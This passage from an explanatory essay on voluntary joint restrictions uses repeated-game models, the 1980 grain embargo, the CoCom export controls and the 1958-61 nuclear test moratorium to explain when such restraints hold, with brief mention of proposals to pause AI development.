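# Voluntary joint restrictions by states and firms: how they are organised and when they hold

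## What a voluntary joint restriction is, and why its members are tempted to break it

On 4 January 1980, eight days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter suspended American grain shipments to the Soviet Union beyond the 8 million tons a year that a standing agreement allowed. The suspension withheld 17 million tons of wheat and corn that the United States had offered the previous October. *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR* (Cochrane, 1980) describes a meeting in Washington on 12 January at which Canada, Australia and the European Community agreed not to replace the missing grain, while Argentina dissented. None of them promised to sell less than before. In return, the United States promised not to increase its sales in the other exporters' traditional markets, and nobody could enforce either promise. The CIA's *USSR* (1981), an intelligence assessment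 of the first year, estimates that the Soviet Union replaced about half of the 17 million tons from other sellers and imported 28 million tons of grain instead of the expected 36 million.

In Washington, the exporters agreed on a voluntary coordinated restriction, a limit that several actors adopt together although no authority above them can impose it. The actors may be governments or firms, and the limit may apply to a product, an activity or the pace of a technology. A moratorium is an agreed or parallel halt to an activity, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Governments have tried such limits on strategic goods, weapons tests and dangerous research since the late 1940s, and proposals to slow the most advanced AI now take the same form. Usually one government, the lead state, proposes the restriction and presses others to join or compensates them for what they lose by taking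 part. This compensation is called a side payment.

A voluntary joint restriction differs from a binding mandate, which is a legal duty that an authority above the participants can enforce against them. Both can exist in the same case. In 1980, American grain traders were under a mandate, while the Canadian government had only made a promise at a meeting.

### Three arrangements

Restraint can come about without any agreement. Each party holds back because it sees the others holding back and expects them to stop holding back if it does. Economists know this pattern best from pricing, where they call it tacit collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report that helped the European Commission to judge mergers, notes that it need not involve any communication between the firms. The report is about restraint that harms customers, but the same reasoning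 applies to restraint the public would welcome.

One weakness of parallel restraint is that the parties may not know what they are restraining. Ivaldi and colleagues, for example, ask whether a Christmas promotion would fall within the spirit of a tacit understanding on prices. An unenforceable agreement can settle such points in advance, but it doesn't always do so. American officials asked the grain exporters for ceilings but got only a reference to "traditional or historic levels", which according to the CIA turned out to mean as much as in any previous year, or more. An agreement like this is shallow, meaning that it requires little more than its members would have done anyway, so perfect compliance with it would prove very little.

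International lawyers are still working out the legal status of such promises. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, has been discussing which indicators distinguish a treaty from a non-binding agreement and what legal implications a non-binding agreement may have. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported that the Commission's drafting committee had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions. A treaty creates a legal duty, but often no body can compel a state to perform it, so much of what follows about incentives also applies to treaties.

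In the remaining arrangement, called national implementation, each state writes the unenforceable agreement into its own law. That law binds the state's firms but leaves the state itself as free as before. In the American part of the grain restriction, for example, exporters needed a licence to ship grain to the Soviet Union, and selling unlicensed American grain there through a third country was illegal. For a time American traders could not sell the Soviets foreign grain either. The US government dropped that last rule in June 1980, while it was still asking other governments to hold back. The following April, Reagan (1981) ended the export restrictions with a two-sentence memorandum to his Secretary of Commerce. The President broke no law by ending them, although a trader who had ignored them a week earlier would have been acting illegally.

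Once a government writes the restriction into national law, a trader in Kansas City no longer has to fear that a local competitor will take the sale, because the law stops both. The government still has to worry about what Canada or Argentina will license. Companies cannot legislate, so a pledge among them becomes mandatory only if a government adopts it.

### The temptation

In a simple example, two sellers would both like a buyer to go without some product. In each period, such as a month or a shipping season, each seller either withholds the product or sells it. The table gives one seller's payoff, in arbitrary units.

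| | The other holds back | The other sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Sell** | 5 | 1 |

Each of the two does better by selling, whatever the other does. A seller gets 5 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other sells. If they meet only once, both sell and get 1 each, although each would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. This situation is called the prisoner's dilemma, and breaking the agreement is called defection.

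Repetition changes the result, because a seller who defects today can lose the other's restraint tomorrow. Suppose that both hold back until one of them notices a breach, and that both sell from then on. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a seller puts on the next period compared with the present one. A seller who keeps the restriction for ever receives

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

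Now let a breach go unnoticed for k periods. The defector collects 5 in each of them and 1 in every period afterwards, which is worth

5(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + d^k/(1 − d).

Restraint lasts if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what the defector gains in each period before discovery, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls afterwards. If the other side notices after one period, d must be at least 0.5, rising to about 0.84 if it takes four periods. Ivaldi and colleagues obtain the same thresholds for two firms that share a market at a high price, because there too the gain from cheating is half the later fall.

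An agreement that meets the condition is self-enforcing. Each member prefers to keep it as long as the others do, so it doesn't need a court to enforce it. Verification, meaning the ways participants check on one another, helps an agreement meet the condition by shortening k.

If d reflected only an interest rate, the required weight of 0.84 would correspond to a rate of about 19 per cent per period. Governments borrow for far less, so interest rates alone are unlikely to explain why restraint fails. But d may still fall below 0.84 because a minister expects to be out of office before the retaliation arrives, a firm is running out of money, or the whole contest may end first.

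### A contest that can end

Let h be the chance in each period that the contest ends for good, after which neither side can gain or lose any more from the other's behaviour. A payoff in the next period then counts only if the contest continues, so d(1 − h) replaces d. With d = 0.95 and a delay of four periods, restraint holds at h = 0.10, where the left side of the condition is 0.53, but fails at h = 0.15, where it is 0.43.

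| Periods before a breach is noticed | Lowest d that supports restraint (no chance of an end) | Highest h that restraint survives, if d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The right-hand column matters most for a race with a decisive finish. The threat of retaliation deters less when the race may end before the retaliation comes. Two parties who could easily restrain each other while the finish was remote may be unable to as it comes near, although neither has become greedier or less honest. Quick detection makes restraint much easier to sustain. A pair who notice a breach after one period can keep to the restriction even when each period has nearly an even chance of being the last, whereas a pair who take twelve monthly periods to notice can do so only when that chance is close to zero.

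Even this calculation overstates how well a restriction holds in a race, because it assumes that the finish is equally likely whatever the parties do. Ivaldi and colleagues make the same assumption when they model an outside innovator that wipes out both firms. They find the same threshold when one of the two firms may make the breakthrough itself, but only because cheating on price does not improve its chances. In a technology race, the forbidden activity is usually the one that leads to the breakthrough. Suppose that the prospect of a breakthrough raises the value of an undetected breach from 5 to 7 per period. The right side of the condition then rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and with d = 0.95 and a delay of four periods, the highest h at which the restriction holds drops from 0.11 to about 0.05.

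In theory, a restriction that ends on a known date is even harder to sustain. Nobody can punish a breach in the last period, so both sides break the restriction then. Because they will break it then anyway, neither has a reason to comply in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A moratorium with a fixed last day has this problem, but less so if the parties expect to renew it.

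### What the model leaves out

The payoffs assume that every member prefers joint restraint to none. This strong assumption was probably wrong for some exporters in the grain case. In the memorandum *Grain Sales to the USSR*, Brzezinski (1980), the national security adviser, told President Carter that Canadian officials considered the embargo "ineffective and burdensome". A government that sees no benefit in the restriction faces no dilemma when it sells. Better monitoring would not persuade it to stop, though a side payment might.

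Retaliation also has to be worth carrying out. In the model, all members respond to one breach by selling, which hurts the defector but also abandons the purpose of the restriction. When Argentina sold freely, the United States did not reopen its own trade to punish it. A coalition that cares about its target will often tolerate a small defector, and a small member can predict this.

Members also cannot always see whether others are complying. Ivaldi and colleagues discuss markets in which a firm that loses its sales cannot tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has collapsed. The firms must then start a price war after every bad period, since a cheat could otherwise always blame weak demand, but they limit its length because demand sometimes really has collapsed. Restraint can therefore break down for a while even when nobody has cheated, and it cannot last at all if demand collapses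 often enough.

Restrictions are harder to sustain in larger and less equal groups. In the pricing model, the weight that firms must place on the future rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.67 with three and 0.9 with ten, because each firm has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others. A firm with lower costs than its rivals also gains more by undercutting them and has less to fear from a price war. The time available to respond to a breach can also change. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which growing computing power leaves less and less time to respond to a secret advance.

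Meeting the condition is not enough to produce restraint. If both sides expect the other to sell, selling is still the best reply at any value of d. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little help in predicting which of the possible outcomes a given industry will reach. Meetings, public promises and a lead state help the sides settle on restraint, even without powers of enforcement.

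### Backfill

Most real restrictions have outsiders, which the two-seller model leaves out. Backfill occurs when a non-member, or a defector, supplies what the coalition withholds. Suppose a coalition controls 90 per cent of the supply to a target and cuts it off completely, and other sellers replace half of the cut. The coalition gives up sales equal to 90 per cent of the target's supply, but the target loses only 0.90 × 0.50 = 45 per cent.

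If all of the replacement comes from outsiders, their sales must rise from 10 to 55 per cent of the old total, a more than fivefold increase. Few producers can do that in a month, but over several years they can build the capacity, and the restriction gives them the customer. So the replaced share tends to grow with time, and a restriction that reduces supply at first may later mostly redirect trade.

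The grain figures follow the same pattern, though the coalition's share was smaller. The 17 million tons came to about 47 per cent of the imports the CIA had expected. Replacement supplies reduced the shortfall to 23 per cent. The missing imports would have cut grain for animal feed by about 8 per cent, but the Soviets drew down their stocks and held the drop to 2 per cent. Meat production fell by 3 per cent, after an already disastrous harvest.

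The other exporters' promise may have had some effect. The CIA and the US Department of Agriculture had estimated beforehand that the Soviets could replace 12 to 15 million tons of grain if the other exporters ignored the embargo and 6 to 9 million if they cooperated. The Soviets actually replaced about 8.6 million tons, which is within the range for cooperation. However, congested Soviet ports also helped keep the figure down. Argentine harbours were too shallow for the largest carriers, so the same tonnage took roughly twice as many ships, and the CIA doubted that Soviet ports could have handled much more grain even if Moscow had found it.

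Backfill also makes defection more tempting, because a member that expects an outsider to take the sale anyway has less to lose if the restriction ends. In the version of the pricing model by Ivaldi and colleagues with outside entry, an even chance that an entrant spoils the market in any period raises the weight members must place on the future for the restriction to hold from 0.5 to 0.67. One remedy among members is a no-undercut rule, under which each promises not to make a sale that another has refused, at least not without consulting that member. The Washington understanding on grain was a loose version of this rule, and it could not restrain sellers who had not made the promise.

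### Questions to ask of every case

Although the United States had expected to provide some 26 of the 36 million tons, many other countries also grow grain. A later CIA note concluded that an embargo could hurt the Soviets only if it included all or most of the major exporters. By then the agency thought the chances of that were remote.

How easily a breach can be seen depends on who handles the goods. CIA's *Grain Embargoes* says the Canadian Wheat Board sold wheat directly to foreign buyers and so controlled where it went, while private firms bought much of the barley at Canadian ports with little control over its destination. The exporters, including Argentina, met regularly with American officials to compare sales and shipping data. The European Community would not share figures on grain passing through its northern ports, citing commercial secrets. Working from incomplete information,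 the CIA thought about 500,000 tons of American grain might have reached the Soviet Union through third countries.

The embargo cost taxpayers money and, at least briefly, lowered the prices farmers received. Corn in Chicago fell from $2.63 to $2.30 a bushel within a week of the announcement but was back above its old level by early February. Wheat in Kansas City, at $4.40 before the announcement, had also recovered by then, but it fell to $3.78 in April and did not return to its old level until September. Cochrane blamed the spring slump in grain prices mainly on the promise of bumper crops. The General Accounting Office's *Lessons to Be Learned From Offsetting the Impact* (1981) describes how the Department of Agriculture bought exporters' undeliverable Soviet contracts and took the grain off the market. Cochrane put the eventual cost to taxpayers at $1.5 billion or less. The department's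 Economic Research Service later found that the embargo had barely changed the overall level of American and world trade. Even so, President Reagan said in a 1981 statement (Reagan Library) that farmers had been "unfairly singled out to bear the burden".

Outsiders can supply what members withhold, and may continue after the restriction ends. Argentina shipped 6 million tons to the Soviet Union in the embargo year, twice what the CIA had expected without an embargo, and signed a contract to supply 22.5 million tons of corn, sorghum and soybeans between 1981 and 1985. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Grain deal helps Soviets edge out US as Argentina's top trade partner*, Argentine officials by then regarded the link with Moscow as firmly established.

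The grain restriction was already weakening in the spring of 1980. Australia and the European Community were willing to hold their sales steady for another year if the other exporters did the same, but Canada appeared unwilling to accept any limit, and Carter wrote to Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau to ask for one. Then the United States signed a grain agreement with China, which Canada and Australia regarded as a breach of the American promise to leave their traditional markets alone. By early 1981 they saw the United States, which had led the restriction, as a defector, and Australia and the Community were the only major exporters still limiting their sales. Reagan, who had campaigned against the embargo, lifted it on 24 April 1981, while the Soviet army was still in Afghanistan.

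## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

The grain exporters' understanding collapsed in under sixteen months, but a much broader restriction on the same target, with equally little legal force, lasted 44 years. From January 1950 to March 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their exports of strategic goods to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a body in Paris that rarely acknowledged its meetings.

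No treaty created the embargo. The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, doubted that the members had ever written down their understanding. Most likely they had made a gentlemen's agreement to follow whatever licensing rules they adopted unanimously. The group began with seven countries and had fifteen by 1953, including West Germany, Canada and Japan. Sweden and Switzerland, which could supply some of the same products, did not join, but they cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably, and tried to avoid sales that would cause a serious quarrel with the members.

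### The lists and the weekly meeting

CoCom had one list for munitions and another for atomic energy, and neither caused much argument. Most of its work concerned a third list, of industrial goods. Many of these were dual-use, meaning civilian products with military potential, such as jet engines and computers. The industrial list had three grades. Members agreed not to sell goods in the top grade unless the whole committee consented. They could sell goods in the middle grade up to a fixed quantity, and goods in the lowest grade freely, provided they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

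According to one estimate that the Office of Technology Assessment reproduced, the number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 in 1958 and was 149 in 1976.

Decisions had to be unanimous because nobody could bind a member that disagreed. This made it hard to add goods to the list, and also hard to sell listed goods, since a single objection could block an exception.

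In 1977, a French company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Hungarian railway would apply to the French government, which could refuse or submit the request to CoCom through its delegates in Paris. Each of the other member governments then studied the request at home. In Washington, the State Department passed it to a working group with members from Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, and with the CIA as adviser. The group considered the computer's specifications, the buyer, the stated use and whether the Hungarians could get something similar from a country outside CoCom. If the members disagreed, the case went up to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries.

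The committee was supposed to decide within 18 days. If it had not, it took up the case again two weeks later, and after that France could grant extensions a week at a time. The delegates could approve the sale, approve part of it or refuse it. With their approval, the French government issued a licence under French law, and the company could ship. A government that did not get approval could still invoke its national interest and allow the sale. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had done so about 12 times in 30 years, although they kept some of their most awkward cases away from the committee.

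Most requests succeeded. In 1977 the committee approved 836 and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31. The United States also made the most requests, 419 of that year's 1,087, partly because American firms led the world in computers. From 1974 to 1977 the committee rejected no American requests. European officials contrasted this with the American objections to other countries' requests, and some suspected Washington of using its slow reviews to delay their companies' sales.

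### Aid, threats and American parts

American aid to Western Europe in 1949, most of it under the Marshall Plan for postwar recovery, came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The United States did not give the aid specifically in return for export controls, but it could work as a side payment, because a government that valued both would hesitate to risk the aid for the sake of the trade. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to about $2.5 billion.

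Congress tried to enforce the embargo with an explicit threat to withdraw aid. The Battle Act of 1951, named after Representative Laurie Battle, provided for ending American aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but let the president continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security. Senator John Sparkman helped persuade the Senate to choose this version over a rival proposal that would have left the president no discretion.

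No president ever cut off aid under the Act. When allies did not comply, presidents used the escape clause, and an exception approved by CoCom gave them a convenient reason to do so. The government published each case, with the country, the product and its value, and this may have discouraged some sales.

The political scientist Michael Mastanduno doubts that coercion explains the early cooperation. In *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), he found that officials in the Commerce and Defense departments suggested coercing reluctant allies in 1950, but the State Department opposed the idea and prevailed. He instead stresses the Korean War, which made West European governments take the danger of a Soviet attack more seriously and accept longer lists. As the fear eased, Britain pressed for shorter lists. In August 1954 the members cut the three grades from a combined total of 474 items to 252,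 and in return, by tacit agreement, the allies improved their enforcement.

The United States had another kind of leverage, which lasted after the aid ended. Under American law, the Commerce Department controlled American goods and technology even after a foreign company had bought them, so a French or British firm needed an American licence to resell them. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) gives the example of John Brown Engineering, a British company that wanted to sell China gas turbines containing General Electric components and know-how. The British government had to ask Washington for a licence. The Americans promised an answer within two weeks, half the usual time, and the company signed a contract worth £3.5 million in December 1971. Eleven years later, the same dependence on American technology drew John Brown into a much larger dispute.

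### Britain abandons the stricter China controls, 1957

During the Korean War the members restricted trade with China more severely than trade with the Soviet Union, and ran these controls through a separate China Committee. The gap between the two sets of rules, called the "China differential", widened in 1954 when the members shortened only the Soviet list. Much of what they refused to sell to China still reached it through other countries, at a higher price.

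According to *Summary Report and Recommendations*, an American policy paper, the British government formally asked Washington in January 1956 to end the differential within a year. Meanwhile, Britain could use exceptions. Selwyn Lloyd, the Foreign Secretary, told the Commons in January 1957 that the exceptions procedure "gives us some latitude" (Hansard, 1957). Other members used it too, and the rule was weakening well before anyone openly broke it. *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (Kalijarvi, 1957) put the exceptions presented for embargoed shipments to China at $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956.

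The United States then offered to relax the China controls in return for tighter ones on the Soviet bloc. On 7 May 1957 France proposed to end the differential within six months to a year, and the United States presented its own plan the same day. Neither plan won unanimous support. On 21 May a group of other delegations offered a compromise. The United States and a majority of delegations accepted it, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it.

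Lloyd announced on 30 May that Britain would in future use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc. It would keep the embargo on goods barred to both under the common list. For goods that British firms could already send to the Soviet bloc without a licence, the government would grant licences for China at once, before amending the regulations. Goods under a quota would have to wait until the committee agreed on amounts. When an opposition MP asked whether the other countries would follow, Lloyd replied, according to Hansard, that he expected most of them to do so, and they did.

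The sums at stake were modest. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) estimated that China would save about $35 million a year on transport and premium prices if every coalition member except the United States dropped its extra controls on trade with China. China's trade with non-communist countries was worth nearly $1 billion. China also retaliated against the controls by withholding coal and iron ore from Japan, to press the Japanese to abandon them, and by buying rubber in more expensive markets that the coalition did not control. West Germany's trade with China more than quadrupled between 1956 and 1958 and Britain's rose by about 150 per cent, both from a low base.

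The United States did not punish Britain. President Eisenhower told reporters on 5 June that he saw little advantage in keeping the differential. Britain's prime minister, Macmillan, believed that Eisenhower's restraint had helped to calm the American reaction, and thanked him for it in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*. The United States kept its own total embargo on China until April 1971.

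In the simple model of repeated restraint, one breach leads everyone to resume unrestricted selling. In 1957 the members instead fell back on a looser rule they already shared. Britain had argued its case for more than a year, announced the change publicly and kept observing the Soviet list, so its partners had little reason to fear that it would sell whatever it liked.

### The Siberian gas pipeline, 1982

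The next dispute concerned goods that CoCom had not agreed to embargo. West European companies had contracted to supply pipe, turbines and compressors for a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres to carry Siberian gas towards Western Europe. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American firms from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. Caterpillar lost an order for pipelaying machines, worth about $90 million, to its Japanese competitor Komatsu.

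On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American licences. John Brown, which had a contract for turbines worth about £104 million, depended on General Electric for the design and essential parts, as did turbine makers in West Germany and Italy. The United States was again using its control over re-exports as leverage, but this time the allied governments had not agreed to the restriction, and the contracts already existed.

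The European governments told their companies to deliver. The British government used a 1980 law that allowed it to forbid compliance with foreign trade restrictions. The French government ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors, and the first left Le Havre in late August. The American government responded by cutting off Dresser France and several other European firms from American goods and technology. The Europeans also pointed out that Reagan had lifted the grain embargo the year before and that in July, during the dispute, he had extended the American grain agreement with Moscow by another year. They objected that he was asking European engineering firms to give up Soviet sales while letting American farmers keep theirs.

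Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982. He said the allies had agreed to study stricter common policies on trade with the East, but France immediately denied joining any such agreement. Siberian gas was reaching Western Europe by early 1984.

CoCom kept working throughout the allies' dispute over the pipeline. According to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*, a high-level meeting held during the dispute in 1983 dealt with the details of export control and with the shortage of staff, space and equipment in Paris. The members could disagree sharply about weakening the Soviet economy and still cooperate on keeping military technology from the Soviet Union.

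### Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987

Britain had changed its policy openly in 1957, but Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, broke the rules in secret. It sold the Soviet Union four large computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million and shipped them to a Leningrad shipyard in the early 1980s. To get an export licence, it told the Japanese authorities that the machines were a simpler model. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the electronics that guided them. The machines could shape ship propellers very precisely, which makes submarines quieter and harder to find.

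CoCom had no inspectors to detect the sale. In December 1985 a former employee of the Japanese trading company that had helped to arrange it wrote to the committee. The Japanese trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, which denied the story, and the ministry dropped the matter. It reopened the case after the Americans presented more evidence, and the affair became public in the spring of 1987, more than four years after the first deliveries. By then the Soviet navy had the machines, and penalties could not recover them.

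CoCom had no power to punish anyone, so national governments did. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and lengthened the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports. A Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, a tiny fraction of what the contract was worth, and gave two employees suspended sentences. The chairman and the president of the parent company resigned. In the United States, several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio on the steps of the Capitol. A law of August 1988 then banned imports of products from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and excluded both parent companies from most government contracts for the same period. Toshiba sold so much in America that access to that market mattered far more to the group than the Tokyo fine.

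The damage is harder to establish. Estimates in Congress put the cost of regaining the lost advantage at tens of billions of dollars. But Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* said only that the machines "may have helped". Norwegian investigators concluded that companies in other member countries had made similar sales.

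Senior officials met in January 1988, at the urgent request of the United States, to discuss tighter enforcement. *U.S. Turns Focus On COCOM, Allies Seek Fewer Restrictions* reported at the time that France and West Germany wanted shorter lists of restricted goods. Shortening the lists in return for tighter enforcement was much the same bargain that had settled the dispute over them in 1954.

### Did it hold back Soviet technology?

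Historians disagree about how much the embargo achieved, partly because so much else held back the Soviet economy. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, who wrote one of the first full studies in 1968, thought it had done little to slow Soviet growth. An episode from 1962 supports his view. The United States persuaded its NATO allies to agree to stop selling large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe, and West Germany made its companies cancel signed contracts. But Britain ignored the decision, and Italy and Japan also sold pipe. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the embargo delayed the pipeline by one year and noted that it had prompted the Soviets to expand their own pipe production.

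Pipe was easy to replace. Computers were a better target because American companies were the preferred or only suppliers of many models, and outside suppliers could not easily undercut them. Even for computers, nobody has separated the effect of the controls from that of central planning. European and Japanese officials and executives whom the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed in the late 1970s generally thought that things would have been only slightly different without CoCom. Their governments would have restricted military exports anyway, and the Soviet Union had too few goods to offer in payment for much more Western technology. The controls probably delayed Soviet access and raised its cost, most of all for advanced machines with few makers, but it is difficult to claim more than that.

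### Why it lasted

In *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno explains the members' effective cooperation between 1949 and 1990 mainly by American leadership. In his account, the allies followed when Washington confined the embargo list to goods of clear military value and held its own exporters to the same standard. They resisted when it tried to damage the Soviet economy as a whole or used export licences to punish Moscow for particular acts. In July 1978, for example, President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS. A French company eventually won the contract, and in April 1979 Carter reversed his decision.

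Other accounts emphasise the allies' own interests. A review of foreign attitudes by a drafting group of the Council on Foreign Economic Policy, which advised President Eisenhower, credits Britain with taking the lead in 1949 in getting Western Europe to agree on controls. West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom was necessary, and that without it Japan might be less careful. Japan could cite the list to refuse Chinese or Soviet requests for goods it preferred not to sell. German and French officials also said that their companies watched foreign competitors for illegal sales, for purely commercial reasons. Gong shows that by the late 1960s the members were using the committee to relax controls together while they competed for Chinese orders.

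The two explanations fit different parts of the embargo. CoCom survived after the mid-1950s, even as American aid shrank and trade with the East grew, which suggests that the allies had their own reasons, beyond American aid and pressure, for withholding weapons and the technology closest to them. But those reasons probably did not extend to the whole list, since the United States cast 30 of the 31 objections in 1977. The restriction on disputed items, such as civilian computers that might help an army, depended on American insistence.

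CoCom's informality made it unenforceable but also helped it survive. West German officials expected it to collapse if the members made it a formal organisation, because France in particular would not acknowledge it publicly and national parliaments would have had to debate the embargo. Exceptions also helped, because a government with an important sale at stake could usually get it approved and so rarely had to choose between its exporters and its allies.

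### The end in 1994

CoCom ended because its target disappeared. By 1990 West European officials no longer believed in a Warsaw Pact invasion, and many, especially in Germany, saw the East as a market. In May of that year the United States proposed reducing the industrial list to a core of the most sensitive items, which the Europeans welcomed. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, and Western governments began to treat Russia as a possible partner in export control. In November 1993 the members agreed to close the committee, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Most members kept the controls in their national law until a looser and wider successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, replaced them in 1996.

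## Halts to nuclear tests and to risky biology, 1958 to today

Participants in a halt give up the activity themselves, and they are often rivals. CoCom's members, by contrast, kept using the technology they denied to an adversary. The nuclear powers have twice stopped testing without a treaty in force, and biologists have several times postponed experiments they could have done. These halts are the closest precedents for proposals to pause AI development.

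### Three governments stop testing, 1958

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The fallout alarmed people around the world. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the others to do the same. It had finished its largest series so far only days earlier, according to an official American history archived online by the human-rights organisation ICAAD. The Americans were about to start a large series of their own, so they would have given up much more than the Soviets by stopping then.

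President Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect a breach of a test ban. Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva that summer to study the question, and Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for American intelligence officers, describes their work. They agreed that listening posts, radio receivers and samples of radioactive debris could reveal explosions in the air down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT. Underground explosions were harder to identify because their seismic waves resemble those of earthquakes. The Western delegation wanted about 650 stations to tell the two apart down to one kiloton, while the Soviets proposed 100. They settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, enough to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons. The unidentified events might lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year. An inspection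 team that reached the right place might still have to drill hundreds of feet to find proof of a test.

The day after the scientists' meeting ended, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not test. He would then extend the halt a year at a time if inspectors were at work and talks on wider arms control were advancing. The American, British and Soviet governments signed no agreement to stop testing. All three rushed through more tests in September and October, before negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October.

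The Soviet Union went on testing for a few days after the halt began. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported that the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations had said his country would continue until it reached rough parity with the United States and Britain for that year. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, declared that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would keep to the halt "for the time being". No more Soviet tests followed. The halt survived this breach in its first week because the other side chose not to resume its own tests.

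### An understanding without terms

American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that the Geneva network would miss more than the scientists had thought. American experts also worried about decoupling, or setting off a bomb in a large cavity to muffle the shock. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that in December 1959 George Kistiakowsky, the president's science adviser, estimated that a suitable hole would cost $20 million to $50 million and doubted that the Soviets would go to such trouble. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the same meeting that there was no evidence they had tested underground. Burr and Montford write that the pessimistic new data turned out to be wrong.

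The officials also feared that the halt would continue by default. The original year had ended in October, and the government had extended the halt to 31 December. Vice President Nixon thought that public opinion would prevent the president from ordering tests within the next sixty days unless the Soviets did something outrageous. Gordon Gray, a special assistant to the president, warned of an "uncontrolled moratorium", in which the United States never tested and nobody ever inspected the Soviet Union. However, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission reported that about 80 per cent of the congressional committee on atomic energy wanted tests to resume in January. Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested telling the public that the government had no present intention of testing, while privately reviewing the decision every week.

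In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) announced on 29 December that the halt would expire two days later. The United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would give notice before any test. His stated reasons were that no satisfactory agreement was in sight and that the Soviet experts would not seriously discuss how to detect underground explosions. The statement kept up the pressure on Moscow without the political damage of an actual test. It also removed the halt's last stated terms, so from January 1960 each side held back only because it expected the other to do so.

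France had never joined the halt. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961, all in the atmosphere. A halt would have left France without a bomb while the three existing nuclear powers kept their arsenals. Soviet diplomats counted France as part of the Western side and warned that its tests could free the Soviet Union to resume testing.

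By the spring of 1960, the negotiators had settled on a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, with a moratorium on the small ones. Only the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium remained for the leaders to decide at a summit in Paris in May. Then the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

### The Soviet resumption and the 1963 treaty

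On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later. Khrushchev's generals had been pressing him to break the halt, and according to the official history in the ICAAD archive, President Kennedy was also studying whether to resume. On 4 September British and American diplomats read an appeal to the Soviet Union to stop, and the Soviet delegate replied by reading the 30 August statement again. Kennedy ordered underground tests the next day.

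The Soviets gained a head start. Preparing a test series takes months, so they must have begun while their diplomats were still negotiating. A network designed to detect explosions would not have revealed the preparations. The United States began underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring. By then the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever built. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

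They then returned to the question of inspections. In 1960 the United States had asked for 20 a year and the Soviets had offered three. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviets withdrew that offer in November 1961. By the end of 1962 they were again hinting at two or three. The Americans had come down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy would have considered five. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

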